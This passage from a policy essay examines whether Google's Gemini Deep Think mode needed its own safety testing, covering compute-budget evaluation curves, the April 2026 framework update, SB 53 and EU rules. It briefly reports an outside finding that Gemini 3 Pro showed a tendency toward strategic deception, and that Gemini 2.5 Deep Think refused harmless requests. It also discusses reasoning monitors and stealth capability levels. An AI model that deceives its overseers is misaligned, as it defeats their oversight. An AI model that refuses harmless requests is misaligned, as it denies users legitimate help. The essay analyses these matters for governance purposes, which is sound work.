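Except for cyber, the card compares Deep Think with the older Gemini 3 Pro rather than with Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own. The rise from 1.04 to 1.27 on RE-Bench and the success on the three situational awareness tasks therefore combine the effects of a better base model and extra computation. If Gemini 3.1 Pro could do as well alone, these results would matter more, because far more people could use that model.

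The earlier reports also described tests by outside groups. One group found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances, though Google judged that the model was not stealthy enough for this to cause severe harm. The February card has no outside results for Deep Think.

It also doesn't report whether people can follow Deep Think's reasoning. Google proposes to guard against misalignment with an automatic monitor that reads a model's reasoning. In November, it rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning records as comprehensible. That figure may not apply to Deep Think, which runs several lines of reasoning at once.

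Gemini 2.5 Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests, and it scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions while staying safe. The February card gives ordinary content safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro but doesn't show whether Deep Think mode still refused too often, an omission that matters to the scientists Google wants as users.

Google does not seem to have filled these gaps. Its web page for the card still showed the same safety results in June 2026. In July, Google DeepMind's page on its framework still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

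### Whether a mode needs its own tests

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought Google's critics were missing the larger problem. Brown's argument went roughly as follows:

1. A model's ability now depends heavily on how much inference compute it uses.
2. Anyone can write software that calls a model many times, and can spend more on each question than Deep Think does.
3. Abilities well beyond Deep Think's were therefore already available to people willing to build such a system.
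4. Safety tests should measure what a model can do with a large budget, such as $1,000 on one task, and a very good scaffold.
5. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro in this way, releasing Deep Think would have added little risk, apart from making a good scaffold available to casual users.

Brown thought most companies' safety frameworks were out of date because they came from around 2023, before extra inference compute made such a difference. That date is somewhat too early, since Google was among the first companies to have a framework and published its first in May 2024. Brown wanted companies to record ability as a curve, showing a model's performance against the dollars spent on a task, instead of as a single score. The important value for safety is the model's performance at the largest budget a likely attacker could afford.

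Mowshowitz replied that Google should have run more tests in either case. If Deep Think's scaffold was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar scaffold when it released that model, and other companies should have done the same with their models. If the scaffold was clearly better, it gave people a new ability and needed its own tests.

Performance depends on the method *s* as well as the budget *c*, so the curve is better written as *f<sub>s</sub>*(*c*). Working out a good method takes skill and money. If a company sells one ready-made, someone with $1,000 can immediately get $1,000 worth of useful computation. Mowshowitz considers this a real change, because current safeguards rely partly on dangerous uses being hard to figure out.

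Poetiq's system supports part of each argument. It beat the December version of Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2 at about 40% of the cost, so outsiders could match Google's mode. But Poetiq specialised in building such systems, and few attackers would have the same skill.

Brown's proposal also has a practical difficulty. Nobody can test every method and budget, and people keep inventing better methods, so a curve that a company measures at release can understate the model's abilities within months. Brown seems to accept some of this. According to BestHub's *Can a $10 Million Inference Budget Uncover AI’s Real Upper Limit?*, a later essay by Brown used the Deep Think episode as an example and called for safety policies to include uncertainty estimates when they extrapolate to high budgets. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Brown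 again proposed evaluating models with curves of performance against compute.

### How Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the argument

Brown and Mowshowitz both assumed that the February version ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When Google revealed that it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Brown's conclusion about this release no longer followed. Outsiders could build a scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro, but for a week they could use the newer model only through Deep Think. Most of the jump on ARC-AGI-2 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

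The revelation also weakened Google's position. A new scaffold on a model that Google had already tested would have been a borderline case. A new base model that more than doubled its predecessor's ARC-AGI-2 score looks much more like a "material increase in performance". Google could answer that better puzzle-solving doesn't make a model more dangerous, and its results partly support that. But it had to run the tests to find that out. The framework in force in February also based reassessment on performance, without first requiring evidence of danger.

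Brown's general argument held up better. When Google compared Deep Think with the plain model on cyber tasks at the same cost, the plain model did better. Mowshowitz also accepted that, after accounting for cost, Deep Think did not look more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But this has been shown only for cyber, and extra computation might make more difference on research tasks, where a model can test its own work.

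Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), including Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, sort these cases more clearly, by the source of the improvement. They call the benefit of extra computation "inference gain" and the benefit of scaffolds and similar additions "systems gain". A third type comes from giving a model restricted assets. They argue that rules aimed at models work less well as more progress comes from outside the base model. The February release combined inference gain and systems gain with an ordinary improvement in the model, and Google's announcement did not separate their effects.

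### The rules since April 2026

Google updated its framework on 17 April 2026, two months after the dispute. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "inference compute" to the conditions that Google tries to reproduce in its tests. This is a step towards what Brown wanted, but the document doesn't specify how much compute to use.

The update also made it easier for Google to decide that a later version needs no full assessment. A later version now needs one only if its performance has improved materially and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google's February position would have been easier to defend under this wording.

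Google normally checks for such improvements when it finishes a round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A new mode for an existing model may involve no further training. In that case, the usual trigger for a check would be missing, though the framework would still allow Google to run one.

According to a note Google DeepMind (2025) added to its post on the previous version, the update introduces "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, in nearly the same words as the old exploratory level. This would make Deep Think's situational awareness results more important, because a model that reaches the level must be regularly assessed for misalignment risk, including risks from its use inside Google.

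The framework still doesn't require a public report on each model or mode. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with, the company "aims" to inform the authorities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the new levels but criticises the limited outside accountability. Google doesn't specify when it will consult external experts or who inside the company can stop a release.

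California law also doesn't settle whether the upgrade required a new report. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. It defines frontier models by the computation used to train them, so a mode that only uses more computation for each answer doesn't count as a new model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that training thresholds become less useful for deciding which models need scrutiny as more of a model's performance comes from inference.

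SB 53 also leaves each developer to explain in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Google appears to use the two-part condition from April. The case for requiring a report was stronger for the February version than for a pure change of mode, because it was the first public release of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that model counted as new or substantially modified, its report was due by 12 February, a week before the card appeared.

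The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google has signed, uses a similar test. Companies must update their risk reports when they have reason to think their case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office and are not necessarily public. Google can therefore add a more powerful mode to a model it has already tested without publishing a separate safety report if it judges that the mode doesn't change the risk enough to require one.
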